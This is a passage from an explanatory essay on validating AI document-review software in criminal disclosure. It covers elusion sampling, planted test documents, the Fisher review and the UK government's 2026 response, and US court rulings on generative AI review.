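Sampling the eyewitness's messages more heavily weakens the check on everything else. With only 500 documents sampled from the other 894,000, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 0.6%, or about 5,400 missed documents instead of 1,800. The office must also weight the results by the size of each group. If the lawyer finds five favourable messages among the eyewitness's 1,000 and none among the other 500, the estimate is 0.5% of 6,000, or 30 missed messages. Treating the 1,500 as one ordinary sample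 would give 3,000.

Targeted sampling makes reviewers more likely to find the kinds of evidence that somebody has thought of. It won't find a message about a different suspect on a stranger's phone unless someone had a reason to look there, so part of the sample should still come from the whole rejected set.

### Testing each label separately

Software can score well overall and still fail on a particular label. Suppose a collection has 1,000 relevant documents, 50 of them favourable to the accused, and the software finds 900 of the relevant documents but only 10 of the favourable ones. Its recall for relevance is 90%, so it would pass a test of relevance alone, even though its recall for favourable evidence is only 20%.

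The labels also need different samples. For "favourable", the office should sample the documents that did not receive the label, because the worst errors are there. For "sensitive", it should sample the documents that did receive the label, because the defence cannot see them. Someone independent of the prosecution has to test the privilege label, because the prosecutor is not allowed to read documents that may be privileged.

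Separate tests require more reading, particularly if the office wants to rely on all of them at once. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari calculate that a single test needs 299 rejected documents with no misses to show an elusion rate of at most 1%. For ten tests to support that claim together at 95% confidence, each needs 528. One reader could save time by answering ten questions about each document, but Harbison and colleagues found that reviewers became slower and less accurate as the number of categories grew. It is probably better for a reader to look for one or two kinds of evidence at a time.

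### Planting known documents

A random sample may contain no favourable documents, so an office can plant some. Before the software runs, someone adds messages known to be favourable to a working copy of the data, then counts how many the software selects. If it selects all 59 of 59, the same arithmetic as before gives 95% confidence that it misses no more than 5% of messages of that kind. The calculation works however rare favourable evidence is in the real data, so planting is useful where elusion tests are weakest.

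The result applies only to messages of that kind, though. Someone who plants 59 versions of "couldn't see his face, too dark" learns whether the software can recognise doubts about identification, but nothing about alibis or how many real messages the software missed. The planted messages also need the slang, spelling mistakes and missing context of messages on a real phone, and people who invent examples tend to make them too clear.

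Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari offer a more disciplined version, which they call a stress test. The tester starts with relevant documents and uses a method fixed in advance to produce variants with, for example, paraphrased text, misspellings or scanning errors. The test gives an upper bound on how often the software misses relevant documents or their variants. The bound covers only the variants that the method produces, so a test using misspellings can show that the software handles bad spelling but not whether it handles irony.

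In continuous active learning, a reviewer who labels a planted message as favourable also trains the program to find similar ones, so a message used to start the search cannot also be a fair test of it. Planted messages can test the officer too. If the software puts one forward and the officer labels it "not relevant", the officer made the mistake. The office needs to log every planted message so that none reaches a schedule or a jury.

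### Repeating the check when the case changes

A test result applies to the question the labeller was answering at the time. Suppose the officer expects the accused to deny being at the stabbing, and the sample shows the software is good at finding documents that raise doubts about identification. The defence statement then says he was there and acted in self-defence. A message saying the victim "always carried a blade" is now favourable to the defence, but neither the software nor the person who labelled the sample was checking for such messages.

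The office can reread the same 1,500 documents with self-defence in mind, because they are still a random sample of what the software rejected. This will show whether the old labels are good enough for the new case. If they aren't, the office has to write new instructions and run the software again. The software will then reject a different set of documents, so the office will need to draw a new sample.

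The office also needs a fresh sample if it uses the misses in the first one to improve the software. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari insist on this because instructions rewritten to catch the misses in a sample will do well on that sample. The temptation to reuse the first sample is strong when a test has just failed and the trial is close.

They do allow an office to use one sample to choose a cut-off, provided it sets the target and the order of testing beforehand. On the four-point scale, the office would first test the rule that selects every document scoring 2 or more, then 3 or more, then 4. It stops at the first failure and keeps the last rule that passed. Each step can only add to the documents missed, so testing several cut-offs on the same sample this way doesn't weaken the 95% confidence.

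### Validating generative review

For generative AI review, Ahmadia and colleagues propose three stages. Lawyers first develop the instructions on a small, varied set of documents. They then test the instructions on a random sample of about 1,000 documents from the real collection, and apply them to everything only if the results are good enough. Whoever writes the instructions should not see the documents used for the test. The team samples again at the end of the review, particularly if people have changed some labels or new documents have arrived, and repeats the test if the instructions or the model change.

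Testing before the full run is an advantage because failures are easier to fix at that stage. But the proposal depends on responsive documents being reasonably common. If 1% of the collection is favourable to the accused, a sample of 1,000 will contain about ten such documents, and even if the software selects all ten, its true recall could be as low as 74%. If the share is 0.1%, the sample will contain about one, from which the lawyers can learn almost nothing about recall.

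Lawyers disagree about whether generative software needs this testing. In *Does the LLMperor Have New Clothes?* (National Law Review, 2024), Grossman, Cormack and Baron describe suggestions that large language models remove the need for the elaborate statistics associated with older software. They doubt that legal review is similar enough to the tasks where these models have shown promise, and ask what validation the models would need. Ahmadia and colleagues say that the established framework applies equally to generative tools.

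They are right about the sample itself. An elusion test uses only the list of rejected documents and a person's labels for some of them, so it works the same way for a keyword search, a classifier or a language model. A model's fluent explanations do not change the calculation, and Ahmadia and colleagues warn against using them in place of the calculation.

Generative software needs some additional tests, however. The same model can give slightly different labels on two runs, so the final sample should come from the documents rejected in the run that the office relied on. Alaofi and colleagues found that GPT-4 sometimes accepted nonsense passages that contained the search query. A random sample of ordinary documents would probably miss this weakness, but a stress test aimed at it could expose it.

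Official certification would not replace this testing. In *Vetting and Validation of AI Enabled Tools*, a chapter written in January 2021, Grossman and Cormack described how a recognised body could certify both review software and the methods for checking it, but said that no organisation had taken on the job. A certificate would help an office choose a program and a sound way to test it, but could not show how well that program, following one officer's instructions, had labelled the messages on a particular eyewitness's phone.

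## The case for leaving the labels to software

A random sample leaves most of the labels unchecked, and many lawyers and officials think that is acceptable. Their arguments often merge three different claims. For the 40,000 messages on the eyewitness's phone, the claims would be:

- Nobody has to read every message. An officer might read the few hundred that the software selected and a sample of the rest.
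- Nobody has to check any label. Whatever the software rejects drops out of the case, and no person reads any of it.
- Nobody has to answer for the labels. If the software rejects "I never really saw his face," no officer or prosecutor is at fault.

A person can accept that nobody needs to read every message and still insist that someone check a sample and that a named officer answer for the result. An office can end up with nobody responsible, even though hardly anyone openly argues for that, if the officer blames the software, the vendor blames the officer's instructions, and the prosecutor never saw the message.

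### More documents than anyone can read

In England and Wales, the argument based on document volume comes mainly from Jonathan Fisher KC, a barrister whom the government commissioned to review disclosure. In *Disclosure in the Digital Age* (2025), Fisher reports that the largest case on the Serious Fraud Office's system held 48 million documents. He calls it "inconceivable" that officers could accurately review and list so many by hand. At ten seconds a document, one person working 1,700 hours a year would need about 78 years to review them all.

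Smaller cases are less clear-cut. According to the Home Office's July 2026 press release *AI to speed up justice under major disclosure reforms*, the average fraud case contains more than four million documents. At the same pace, a team of thirteen could read them in about six months, but it would be very expensive. One officer could read the 40,000 messages on the eyewitness's phone in about three weeks, which seems feasible in a murder case. But the police may seize more than one phone. Fisher cites an estimate of 7.4 digital devices in the average home, and if each held 40,000 messages, the same officer would need about 22 weeks.

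The largest cases have too many documents for people to read them all, but people can still check a sample, because the work depends on the size of the sample. A lawyer who reads 1,500 rejected documents at ten seconds each needs about four hours, whether the collection holds 40,000 documents or 48 million.

Fisher also considered giving the defence access to everything, an approach known as "the keys to the warehouse". He rejected it because it would require a different philosophy of justice, changes to data protection law and much more public money. The government has since turned down his narrower proposal to let prosecutors return a lone defendant's own material without listing it. The accused therefore still depends on the prosecution's labels, so their accuracy matters more than it would under open access.

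Fisher reasons that technology created the flood of documents, so it should also provide the solution. The flood explains why people need help, but it isn't evidence that the technology is accurate. Fisher met more than 200 people in over 80 sessions, so his account of the burden has wide support, but he lists the lack of data on how disclosure performs as a limitation of his review.

### Consistency and human error

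Supporters of software also point out that people are unreliable reviewers. Bauer (2018), writing about American civil litigation, argues that it makes little sense to hold technology-assisted review (TAR) to a higher standard than manual review, which research has found to be notoriously inconsistent. She wants courts to give a party's choice of TAR at least as much deference as a choice of manual review. John Facciola, a retired US magistrate judge, makes a similar complaint in his foreword to The Future Society and IEEE's *Model Protocol of ESI* (electronically stored information). He recalls that after his talks on the evidence for TAR, someone would always insist that "a lawyer has to look at every document to do the job."

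The Redgrave figures support the argument about human error, since the contract lawyers rejected a third of the documents that the expert accepted. Fisher adds a problem specific to criminal cases. Some officers did not know whether the legal test for disclosure was objective or depended on their own opinion. An officer who makes that mistake might withhold the eyewitness's message because he believes she saw the attacker clearly. Software given the correct test would at least apply the same wording to every message.

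But Bauer describes software that learns from documents a lawyer has labelled by hand. The software's record is therefore evidence for lawyers and software working together, and doesn't show what happens when no one checks any of the labels. Consistent labelling helps the accused only if the labels are right, and the officer who misunderstands the test may also write the software's instructions. The software would then repeat his mistake across the whole phone.

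Bauer's demand for equal treatment is fair, but it is a reason to test people and software in the same way. An office that would reject a human team for missing a third of the favourable documents should also reject a program that misses a third, and it can only learn how many each misses by measuring both.

### Delay and staff time

Delay can harm the accused, who may spend it in prison awaiting trial, and victims, who have to wait longer for an outcome. Fisher finds that digital material slows cases, particularly those involving fraud, organised crime and serious sexual offences. The Home Office hopes software will get relevant material to defence lawyers sooner, so they can build their case earlier.

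Labelling is only one cause of delay, however. According to government figures, about 20,000 devices may be waiting for forensic analysis at any one time, and software cannot label the contents of a phone until someone has copied them. Mistakes also cause delay when they surface late, as happened when the Serious Fraud Office discovered the unopened files shortly before the London Mining trial.

The Home Office cites an estimate that officers spent 532,000 hours in 2022/23 on disclosure and case files for cases that the Crown Prosecution Service then decided not to pursue. Fisher's figure for 2023 is 306 officers working full time on such cases, which is about the same amount of work. Both figures include building case files, and Fisher's also includes blacking out personal details, so better labelling would save only part of that time. Neither Fisher nor the Home Office says how much. The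 Home Office also expects PoliceAI, its new national centre for AI in policing, to free six million hours a year by 2028, but that figure covers all of the centre's work.

The best version of the argument is that officers should stop reading obvious junk and spend the time on difficult documents. The government takes this view in its formal response to Fisher, where it wants professionals to spend their time on analysis and disclosure decisions. In the press release, though, ministers promise that officers will spend more time "tackling crime on the streets". That may be a good use of police time, but it doesn't make the labels more accurate. If software saved 100 hours of reading on the eyewitness's phone and the office kept ten of those hours for checking, an officer could read 3,600 of the rejected messages.

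### What the government agreed to in July 2026

Ministers promised in the Home Office's *Update on the Government Response to Part One of the Independent Review* (2026) to respond to Fisher by 20 May 2026, but did not do so until 14 July. They also replied to ten recommendations on disclosure from Sir Brian Leveson, who had published the second part of his review of the criminal courts in February.

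Fisher's Recommendation 7 would change the Code of Practice at three points. The table's last column shows what could happen to the eyewitness's message if the software got each decision wrong.

| Decision | What Fisher proposed | The eyewitness's message |
|---|---|---|
| Is it relevant? | Software may identify relevant material, and nobody has a duty to review every item by hand | Nobody lists it, and the prosecutor never learns of it |
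| Might it meet the disclosure test? | Software may help the disclosure officer, who need not review every item by hand | It is on a schedule, but the officer does not point it out |
| Does it meet the test? | Software may assist the prosecutor with a large volume of possible items | The prosecutor withholds it |

Fisher expressly excused people from reading every item for the first two decisions only. For the last, he proposed that software could "assist" the prosecutor. The Home Office accepted the recommendation in slightly different words. It listed all three uses and added that there should be no expectation of manual review for every item in all cases, which appears to cover the prosecutor's final decision as well.

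That wording gives some support to the SCL commentary by Jake Eddison-Cook of the law firm Peters & Peters, who saw approval for labelling without any human review. He is right about individual documents, since leaving the eyewitness's message unread would not by itself break the proposed Code. He goes too far if he means that an office could do without people altogether, because the government leaves legal duties and professional judgment with the police and prosecutors.

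The government has accepted that no one has to read every document, but it still holds someone responsible. It has not settled whether a person must check at least some of the labels. At least until further rules arrive, an office could claim to be following the July wording whether it sampled thousands of rejected messages or none. Eddison-Cook thinks the reform partly brings the law into line with existing practice in cases with hundreds of thousands of documents.

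### The protocol and the forum

The government attached safeguards to the change, but most of them do not exist yet. One is a protocol on AI across the police and prosecution agencies. It will cover human oversight, accountability, testing, record-keeping, accuracy, bias and how well people can explain the results. Police, prosecutors, defence lawyers and judges will help to develop it. It will build on a procedure for using AI in investigations that police chiefs and the Crown Prosecution Service have already agreed.

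The government has not defined what the protocol means by "appropriate human oversight". A useful protocol would specify how many rejected documents a person must read, who chooses them and what result would stop the office from relying on the software.

Fisher also wanted a working group of police, prosecutors, defence lawyers and judges to examine the software. The Home Office agreed to a forum but split it into two groups. An operational group of law enforcement and similar bodies will work on standards for setting up the software and ways to assess its performance. A separate engagement group will include defence lawyers and judges, and will promote transparency and a shared understanding of the tools.

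Eddison-Cook welcomes the defence's inclusion in the forum but notes that the press release omits it, listing only members from policing, the judiciary, prosecution and government. The division of work matters as much as the membership. If the operational group decides how software should be configured and the engagement group hears about it afterwards, defence lawyers will understand the settings better but have little influence over them. The government has not yet written the terms of reference, so it could still give the engagement group a say in the standards.

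### Schedules made from metadata

Fisher's Recommendation 9, on metadata schedules, may help the defence more directly. A metadata schedule lists items by file details such as date, sender and recipient, so no officer has to write a description of each one. The government will amend the Code to allow such schedules alongside written descriptions and block listing, and has promised guidance to keep the entries informative.

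A metadata schedule for the eyewitness's phone would be far better than an entry reading "39,000 messages, witness's handset", because it could show that she wrote to a friend an hour after the stabbing. The defence lawyer still couldn't read the message, but would have a good reason to ask for it. Eddison-Cook thinks these schedules could help people who want to challenge a disclosure decision. But they cannot help with a message that the software has labelled "not relevant", because it will not be on any schedule.

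Under Leveson's Recommendation 84, AI would summarise the listed items once pilots had succeeded. A bland summary such as "witness and friend discuss the evening" could hide the value of a message almost as well as a wrong label. The Home Office will test software for schedules in real working conditions before introducing it in stages. It has not made the labelling change depend on a similar pilot, although it says the protocol will set expectations for testing. The labelling change seems to need a pilot more, because a wrong relevance label hides an item completely, while a poor summary at least shows the defence that the item exists.

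### Telling the defence how the software was used

In Crown Court cases, the Crown Prosecution Service prepares a Disclosure Management Document, which explains how it is handling disclosure. Fisher's Recommendation 24 would add details of the technology and the steps taken to check its quality. It would also require an officer to certify what the team had done to configure the software correctly and operate it competently in that case.

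The government accepted Recommendation 24 in principle and agreed in principle to expand the document, as long as only information relevant to the particular case is compulsory. Eddison-Cook nevertheless lists the recommendation among the transparency proposals that the government declined to commit to. The government did resist the certificate after police and other agencies raised concerns about personal certification, and concluded that any transparency about technology should refer to assurance across the whole organisation. A defence lawyer may therefore get a description of the software and how the office tested it, but probably without an officer personally certifying it.

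The government's position is defensible, because a disclosure officer cannot vouch for how a company trained its model, and the threat of personal blame might discourage people from taking the job. But Fisher's certificate covered configuration and operation, which the office largely controls. Assurance across the organisation can also miss a particular team's mistakes. The Serious Fraud Office had guidance on how punctuation affected its searches, yet two case teams did not know about it. A certificate for each case would have given someone a reason to ask about the guidance.

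In Recommendation 23, Fisher proposed that the defence receive the Disclosure Management Document at least seven days before the plea and trial preparation hearing, an early hearing in the Crown Court. The Home Office sees the benefit but considers it too early to commit, because ministers have not decided when that hearing should take place. It also fears that a rigid deadline would lead to worse documents. It would prefer to run a pilot and then invite the committee that writes the criminal procedure rules to consider a change. Until then, the defence may get the document too late to question the software's settings before the hearing.

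For the most serious and complex cases, Fisher proposed an Intensive Disclosure Regime. The prosecution would give the court full details of how it had configured and used its software, and the judge could order more. At a special hearing, the judge would also oversee how the defence got information about the software and possibly access to it. This would answer many of the defence's complaints, but the government has committed only to exploring a pilot. It has not decided which cases would qualify, so it is unclear whether a murder case that depends on one phone would be included.

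### Defence searches and early objections

Leveson's Recommendation 87 would let the defence propose search terms for unused material, subject to the judge's decision, and receive the results. In the stabbing case, the defence lawyer might ask for every message containing "face", "saw" or "dark". A search that handled punctuation properly would find "I never really saw his face" even if a language model had missed its significance. The search would take seconds and require no access to the model.

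The government agrees in principle that the defence should have tools to scrutinise disclosure decisions. It wants more work on deadlines, the judge's discretion and how the proposal would operate with AI. Agencies broadly supported the idea but worried about cost and delay. Those concerns are legitimate, since a search for "saw" could return thousands of private messages unrelated to the stabbing. A judge could limit the search to the week after the attack.

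The search would have to cover everything on the phone to act as a check on relevance labels. Recommendation 87 refers only to "unused material", which leaves out anything the software labelled "not relevant".

These promises are still unfinished, but other parts of the package would put pressure on the defence to object sooner. Under Recommendation 7, defence lawyers should raise any objection to the prosecution's method as early as possible and link it to their defence statement. Ministers will also ask the rule committee to consider new factors for judges to weigh when they receive a late application for disclosure, including how far the defence engaged with the prosecution's plan. They also see value in Leveson's proposal to stop the defence from raising new issues at trial without good cause, but only for disclosure issues.

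Early objections save time, and Fisher heard accounts of defence lawyers using late requests as a tactic. But a lawyer cannot object early to the rejection of a message she doesn't know about. Judges would also consider whether the material was necessary for a fair trial, and the government promises safeguards for legitimate new issues. Defendants will rely heavily on those protections if the prosecution has not explained its software in time.

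### What has changed since July

The government that made these promises has since left office, and the government website now labels the press release as a publication of the "2024 to 2026 Starmer Labour government". Law360's *Gov't Keeps Judge-Only Trials For Complex Fraud Cases*, published in October 2026, reports that the new ministers have rolled back wider jury reforms but still intend to allow trials without a jury in long and complex fraud cases. These cases have the most documents, but trying them without a jury does not change what the prosecution must disclose.

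The Crown Prosecution Service's *Director's Guidance on Charging, seventh edition* (2026) takes effect on 17 November. Its new disclosure arrangements for magistrates' courts, which deal with less serious cases, cannot begin until the government amends both the Code of Practice and the Attorney General's guidelines. Although these arrangements are separate from the AI reform, they are indirect evidence that the revision of the Code is unfinished and that the July promise on software is not yet law.

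The July press release sets out plans for every police force to have tools that summarise digital material in 2027. Eddison-Cook expects lawyers to encounter such software in live cases well before the new rules in the Code are complete.

### The Serious Fraud Office and Rolls-Royce

The Serious Fraud Office began using AI to label documents long before the Fisher review. Legal Futures' *Bad news for barristers* reports that the office tested OpenText's Axcelerate software during its investigation of Rolls-Royce. The company had provided about 30 million documents, some of which might be privileged. Independent barristers had previously sorted such documents. The software processed more than half a million documents a day, which the office described as 2,000 times faster than a human lawyer. At those rates, the software would need about 60 days to process all 30 million, while one lawyer,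 at about 250 documents a day, would need 120,000 working days.

The office then adopted Axcelerate for its new cases and expected that it would eventually also remove documents unrelated to an investigation. This example supports the volume argument, since no realistic number of barristers could have matched the software's pace. But the published account gives no recall, precision or elusion rate, so readers cannot tell how many privileged documents the software missed or how many other documents it wrongly withheld from investigators. The watchdog also found that the office relied on outside lawyers to understand what was privileged, which suggests that human judgment is still needed.

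Rolls-Royce could also recognise its own lawyers' advice if investigators used it, so the case is a poor guide to whether the "favourable" label should be left to software.

The office has published little about what it plans to automate next. Its director, Graham McNulty, welcomed the July reforms and the possible Intensive Disclosure Regime pilot, and said he wanted to bring disclosure practice "fully into the digital era". He did not name a program or say which labels it would assign.

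This shortage of results is the best argument against the general claim that software has proved itself. Most of the accuracy figures come from civil litigation, and the public record of a major criminal case gives only speed. The government accepts the need for more data. Fisher asked for better data, including reasons for adjournments, training records and studies of how long disclosure takes, but none of those measures would count favourable documents that software had missed. The new forum is due to agree measures of accuracy, and it could ask police forces to run elusion tests on completed cases. The results would also be useful evidence for capital trials in America, where the problem of volume is similar but the English safeguards do not apply.

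### Unequal access to the software

Even good software can make a trial less fair if only one side understands it. The government plans to invest £115 million over three years in AI and automation for the police but offers the defence nothing comparable. Ministers agree that legal aid fees should support early work on disclosure, but acknowledge that few lawyers claim the payment already available before charge. They have promised to consider how to encourage more claims.

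Fisher recommended giving defence firms licensed access to the tools that investigators buy. His stated purpose was to make it easier to transfer schedules and documents that the prosecution had already decided to disclose. Such a licence would help a small firm search what it receives, but would not let it test what the software rejected. The July response contains no commitment to provide the licences.

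Law360's *AI Disclosure Reforms May Shift UK Fraud Fight Tactics* reports that experts expect the reforms to make investigators' work easier but change what they and defence lawyers fight over. Eddison-Cook thinks they will fight over settings, training data, instructions and audit trails. A company accused of fraud can hire a specialist to examine these, though that is expensive. A legal aid solicitor in a murder case may have neither the money nor the expertise.

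He suggests three ways to provide independent expertise, all with drawbacks. A statutory regulator could accredit the software, but it might be slow and check paperwork more closely than results. A single expert, agreed by both sides, could explain to the court how the prosecution used a program in a particular case, but this would add to the cost of every trial that needed one. Private specialists could start sooner, but some may sell review software to the agencies whose work they would be judging.

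For a murder case, the shared expert looks most useful, because the question is what happened on one phone. The expert could check the instructions, the cut-off and the files that produced no text instead of reading all 40,000 messages. This would take much less time and could reveal the faults most likely to hide several messages at once.

### Responsibility without a name

In Solicitors Journal's *AI to transform police disclosure process*, criminal lawyer Rebecca Smart warns of a "computer says no" culture in which people treat faulty results as neutral and beyond challenge. The July response leaves the legal duties with people, but a duty is weak in practice if nobody can say who made the decision. For example, the officer may have accepted the supplier's default cut-off, a colleague may have written the instructions, and the prosecutor may have seen only the selected messages.

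Fisher also recommended appointing one person to oversee the reforms and keep the disclosure system under review. For now, senior civil servants from three departments will meet regularly, while ministers decide on wider arrangements for the courts. The government did accept that when the Court of Appeal overturns a conviction because of a disclosure failure, the prosecuting authority should investigate the cause and consider whether other cases are affected. Such an investigation is valuable when software is used, since one bad setting can affect many trials, but it begins only after somebody has found the missing document and won an appeal.

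An office could assign responsibility without asking anyone to read every message. It could name the person who approved the instructions and cut-off, the person who checked the sample, and the prosecutor who decided that the results were good enough. Each would answer for a decision that a court could ask about, but none would guarantee that the software made no mistakes.

### A label that nobody can explain

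The commentator in Mondaq argues that AI adds decisions that the defence cannot see and the prosecution may not understand. Private companies choose the training data and design the models, and may treat the details as trade secrets. In his example of a fraud case with five million documents, software told to look for evidence that people knew of the fraud might find messages containing "scheme" or "fake" but miss an innocuous email that helps the defence. He fears that nobody will be able to explain why.

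The difficulty of explaining the software's labels matters less when the question is how well it performs overall. A person can check a sample of the messages it rejected without knowing anything about the model. Human decisions are often hard to explain too, and a contract lawyer who rejected a message two years ago is unlikely to remember why.

A defence lawyer can ask a human reviewer what he was looking for, but cannot rely on a language model's explanation in the same way. This problem is much more serious when the defence has found one missing message and wants to know what else the software missed for the same reason.

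The office can still investigate if it has kept the exact instructions, the version of the model, the cut-off and the text the software received. An expert can then run the message through the model again, perhaps adding the time it was sent, including the friend's reply or telling the model that identification is in dispute. If one of those changes turns "not relevant" into "relevant", the office has a good idea of which other messages to reread. If it kept only the final labels, or the supplier has withdrawn that version of the model, the defence may have to ask for people to read the rejected messages.

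## Rules that let courts and opponents test the labels

A judge decides whether a defence lawyer can get the instructions, the cut-off or a test result. American judges have mostly faced that question in civil cases, beginning with *Da Silva Moore v. Publicis Groupe* in 2012. Andrew Peck, then a magistrate judge in New York, wrote the opinion in that case, which was the first to approve TAR. In *Court greenlights generative AI for document review*, Peck (2026) recalls holding that lawyers could use TAR in suitable cases with many documents, provided they followed a reasonable process with quality control and proportionate costs.

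In the summer of 2026, two magistrate judges in the Northern District of California ruled one day apart on how far an opponent may test such a process, and they reached different conclusions.

### Schulte v. LinkedIn

In *Schulte v. LinkedIn*, subscribers accuse the company of monopolising its market and overcharging them. The two sides had already agreed on a protocol for handling electronic documents, which Minerva26's *You Can't Compel What You Didn't Negotiate* (2026) dates to 2023. The protocol required each side to disclose any plan to use TAR to filter out non-responsive documents.

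On 15 May 2026 LinkedIn gave the plaintiffs 25 search strings and disclosed that it would use aiR for Review, the generative program, on the documents they found. ComplexDiscovery's *Federal magistrate judge treats LinkedIn's Relativity aiR workflow as TAR* recounts that the plaintiffs asked for more information eight days later. LinkedIn replied that it had used no training documents, that the program would make the final decision on whether each document was responsive, and that people would check samples from each category. The program had 204,444 documents to label.

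The plaintiffs asked Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler to stop LinkedIn from using the search strings first, to make it run the program over all the files of 19 employees, and to make it disclose its test results. The results would have included the estimated elusion rate, the error rate and the number of people checking the program's labels. Beeler refused all three requests in an order signed on 30 June and entered on 1 July.

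The plaintiffs' objection to the search strings had some merit, because LinkedIn's samples came only from documents the program had labelled and could not show what the strings had removed. But eDiscovery Today's *Discovery on Discovery Over Defendant's Use of Relativity aiR Denied* (2026) quotes Beeler's answer that the plaintiffs had not shown any of the 25 strings to be deficient and had apparently raised no concerns when they received the list. Two employees' files alone came to about 800 gigabytes, so running the program on everything would have been expensive. She told both sides to discuss the strings within 21 days and let the plaintiffs return with specific objections.

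Beeler gave two reasons for refusing the test results. First, she regarded aiR for Review as a form of TAR, so LinkedIn had met the protocol's requirements by disclosing it. Second, the plaintiffs were asking for "discovery on discovery", an inquiry into how the other side searched for documents. Courts dislike such inquiries because they rarely bear on the dispute and often cost more than they are worth. Following a 2024 ruling, Beeler required a "specific deficiency" in LinkedIn's production. The plaintiffs had pointed only to the number of documents the program would label, which she did not think was enough.

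Peck calls the decision the first from a federal court to accept generative AI making the final decisions on responsiveness, but acknowledges that the plaintiffs never challenged this use and the judge never questioned it. HaystackID's *"Search, Forward" with AI* adds that Beeler did not call AI review better than the alternatives or encourage lawyers to use it. Her order is therefore weak support for leaving every label to software, and stronger support for keeping an opponent from seeing how well the software worked. The plaintiffs needed evidence of a fault before they could get the figures most likely to reveal one. As ComplexDiscovery points out, only the side that ran the review has the data needed to calculate elusion.

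The UK's Competition Appeal Tribunal was more cautious in *Gormsen v. Meta* in December 2025. ComplexDiscovery reports that the tribunal neither required nor banned AI review. It accepted the technology as an aid to human reviewers under rigorous checks, but questioned whether tools based on large language models could handle such a complex case.

### FTC v. Uber

On 2 July, Magistrate Judge Thomas Hixson ordered Uber to let the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) see some of the documents that Uber's reviewers had rejected. The FTC, which enforces consumer protection law, accuses Uber of tricking customers into a paid subscription. Uber's reviewers labelled documents, and a TAR program learned from their labels. Uber had handed over about 18,000 documents and said it was 25% finished. From these figures the FTC calculated a total of about 72,000, which it thought far too low. Uber answered that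 its 25% estimate left out messages on Slack, a workplace chat service, and that the total would probably be about 156,000.

The FTC first asked Hixson to raise the program's recall target from 75% to 85%. He refused because the documents were due in only 11 days. Uber could therefore meet its target while missing a quarter of the responsive documents. A civil litigant may accept that to save money, but the Brady rule does not allow prosecutors to withhold a quarter of the favourable evidence.

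The FTC also wanted to see some of the training documents that Uber's reviewers had marked non-responsive. According to eDiscovery Today's *Random Sample of Training Documents Granted by Court* (2026), the reviewers had marked about 10% of documents responsive. Uber attributed the low rate to its broad search terms, while the FTC suspected that the reviewers were too strict. Hixson wrote that there was "no real way to answer that question without data." He ordered Uber to hand over a random sample of 300 documents marked non-responsive, excluding any privileged ones. If the sample showed that the program was learning from bad labels, he could order Uber to retrain it.

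Uber argued that its training documents were work product, meaning material prepared by lawyers for a case, which an opponent usually cannot see. Hixson replied that if marking a document non-responsive revealed a lawyer's thinking, marking one responsive would too, and nobody would ever have to produce anything. Uber had relied on *Winfield v. City of New York*, a 2017 case, but the court in that case had ordered a sample of 300 documents.

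The two sides also disagreed about where the 300 documents should come from. Uber suggested the program's output, but the FTC wanted the first set of training documents. Hixson sided with the FTC, partly because Uber could deliver those documents before the deadline. This sample can show whether the reviewers understood "responsive" too narrowly, but checking whether the program later missed documents with unusual vocabulary would require a sample of the documents it rejected.

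Neither the FTC nor the LinkedIn plaintiffs had identified a missing document. But the 10% rate in the FTC's case was a possible sign of a fault, whereas the 204,444 figure in LinkedIn's was only the size of a collection. The FTC also asked for something small. Berman, Ghavi and colleagues (2026), in *When the AI Is the Reviewer*, emphasise that LinkedIn could also rely on a protocol that settled what it had to disclose. They expect rulings to vary where no protocol settles this, as courts' rulings already have in older TAR cases.

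Hixson's order would need changing for generative review, which has no training documents. The nearest equivalents are the written instructions and a random sample of what the program rejected. Arnold & Porter's *Court Declines to Give Generative AI Review Special Scrutiny* (2026) supports treating generative review as ordinary TAR because the steps stay the same. That makes sense for sampling, but a protocol written for TAR may require a party to share training documents that don't exist without requiring it to share the instructions.

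Berman and colleagues think it is unsettled whether instructions count as work product and whether courts will order disclosure of the program's written explanations. aiR for Review also writes an argument against each of its own labels, listing assumptions and facts that could change the result. For "I never really saw his face", it might write that the message would matter if the writer had witnessed the attack. That sentence could be very useful to a defence lawyer challenging the label, even if it does not reflect how the model chose the label.

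### Agreeing on the tests beforehand

Rule 26(f) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure requires the two sides to state their views on electronic documents in a discovery plan. They often then negotiate a protocol, which the judge can turn into an order. Neither side has produced documents at that stage, so neither has to prove that the other's production was deficient. EDRM's *Court Holds That an ESI Protocol Must be Specific* describes a 2025 case in which artists were suing the AI company Stability AI and others. The defendants' draft protocol did not mention validation, and the court held that it should.

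On 7 July 2026, less than a week after the Uber order, another magistrate judge in the same district approved a much more detailed protocol in *James v. Cerebras Systems*. eDiscovery Today's *Comprehensive ESI Protocol Includes Hyperlinked Files, Generative AI and More* (2026) lists the terms the parties agreed to. The second column shows what the defence would learn about the eyewitness's phone under similar terms.

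| Agreed term | What the defence would learn or gain |
|---|---|
| Name the model, its version and where it runs | Whether an expert can repeat the labelling |
| Describe any filtering before the program runs | Whether a search for "knife" removed the message first |
| List file types the program cannot handle, and how the party will review them | Whether anyone listened to the voice notes |
| Disclose all instructions, and any change within three business days | Whether anyone asked for doubts about identification |
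| Keep at least 24 hours of a chat together | More questions would stay with their answers |
| Report a test on a sample of the rejected documents | How many rejected messages a person read |
| Expect an elusion rate of no more than 3% | Whether the software met that limit |

The 3% limit would be almost useless for favourable evidence, which may make up less than 3% of a phone's messages. A version for criminal cases would need a target for recall or, if favourable evidence is too rare to measure recall, planted messages.

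The disclosure terms are much more useful. Minerva26 notes that the Cerebras parties volunteered almost everything that Beeler refused to order, and advises lawyers to negotiate for it at the start. Negotiation works when each side has documents the other wants, but a person charged with murder has little to trade, and the prosecution has already seized his phone.

### Signatures and recovered documents

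Under Rule 26(g) of the civil rules, a lawyer must sign every response to a discovery request. By signing, the lawyer certifies that they made "a reasonable inquiry" first, but not that the search found everything. The stricter certification that something is "complete and correct" applies only to certain disclosures that a party must make without being asked.

ComplexDiscovery notes that Rule 26(g) has never required a lawyer to read every document. When software makes the decisions, the lawyer's inquiry consists of writing good instructions, sampling the results and keeping records of the tests. The rule therefore makes a named person responsible for the labels, though courts have seldom punished anyone for breaking it over electronic documents. Carlton Fields' *The Role of Rule 26(g) in E-Discovery* gives an example from 2013, *Branhaven v. BeefTek*, in which the lawyer had done "little,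 or nothing" to inquire before signing. A lawyer who ran a poor program but checked a small sample would be much less likely to be punished.

Rule 26(g) is a civil rule, so prosecutors do not sign under it. A criminal court could ask for a similar signed certification, but the British government has resisted personal certificates, which suggests that police and prosecutors would object.

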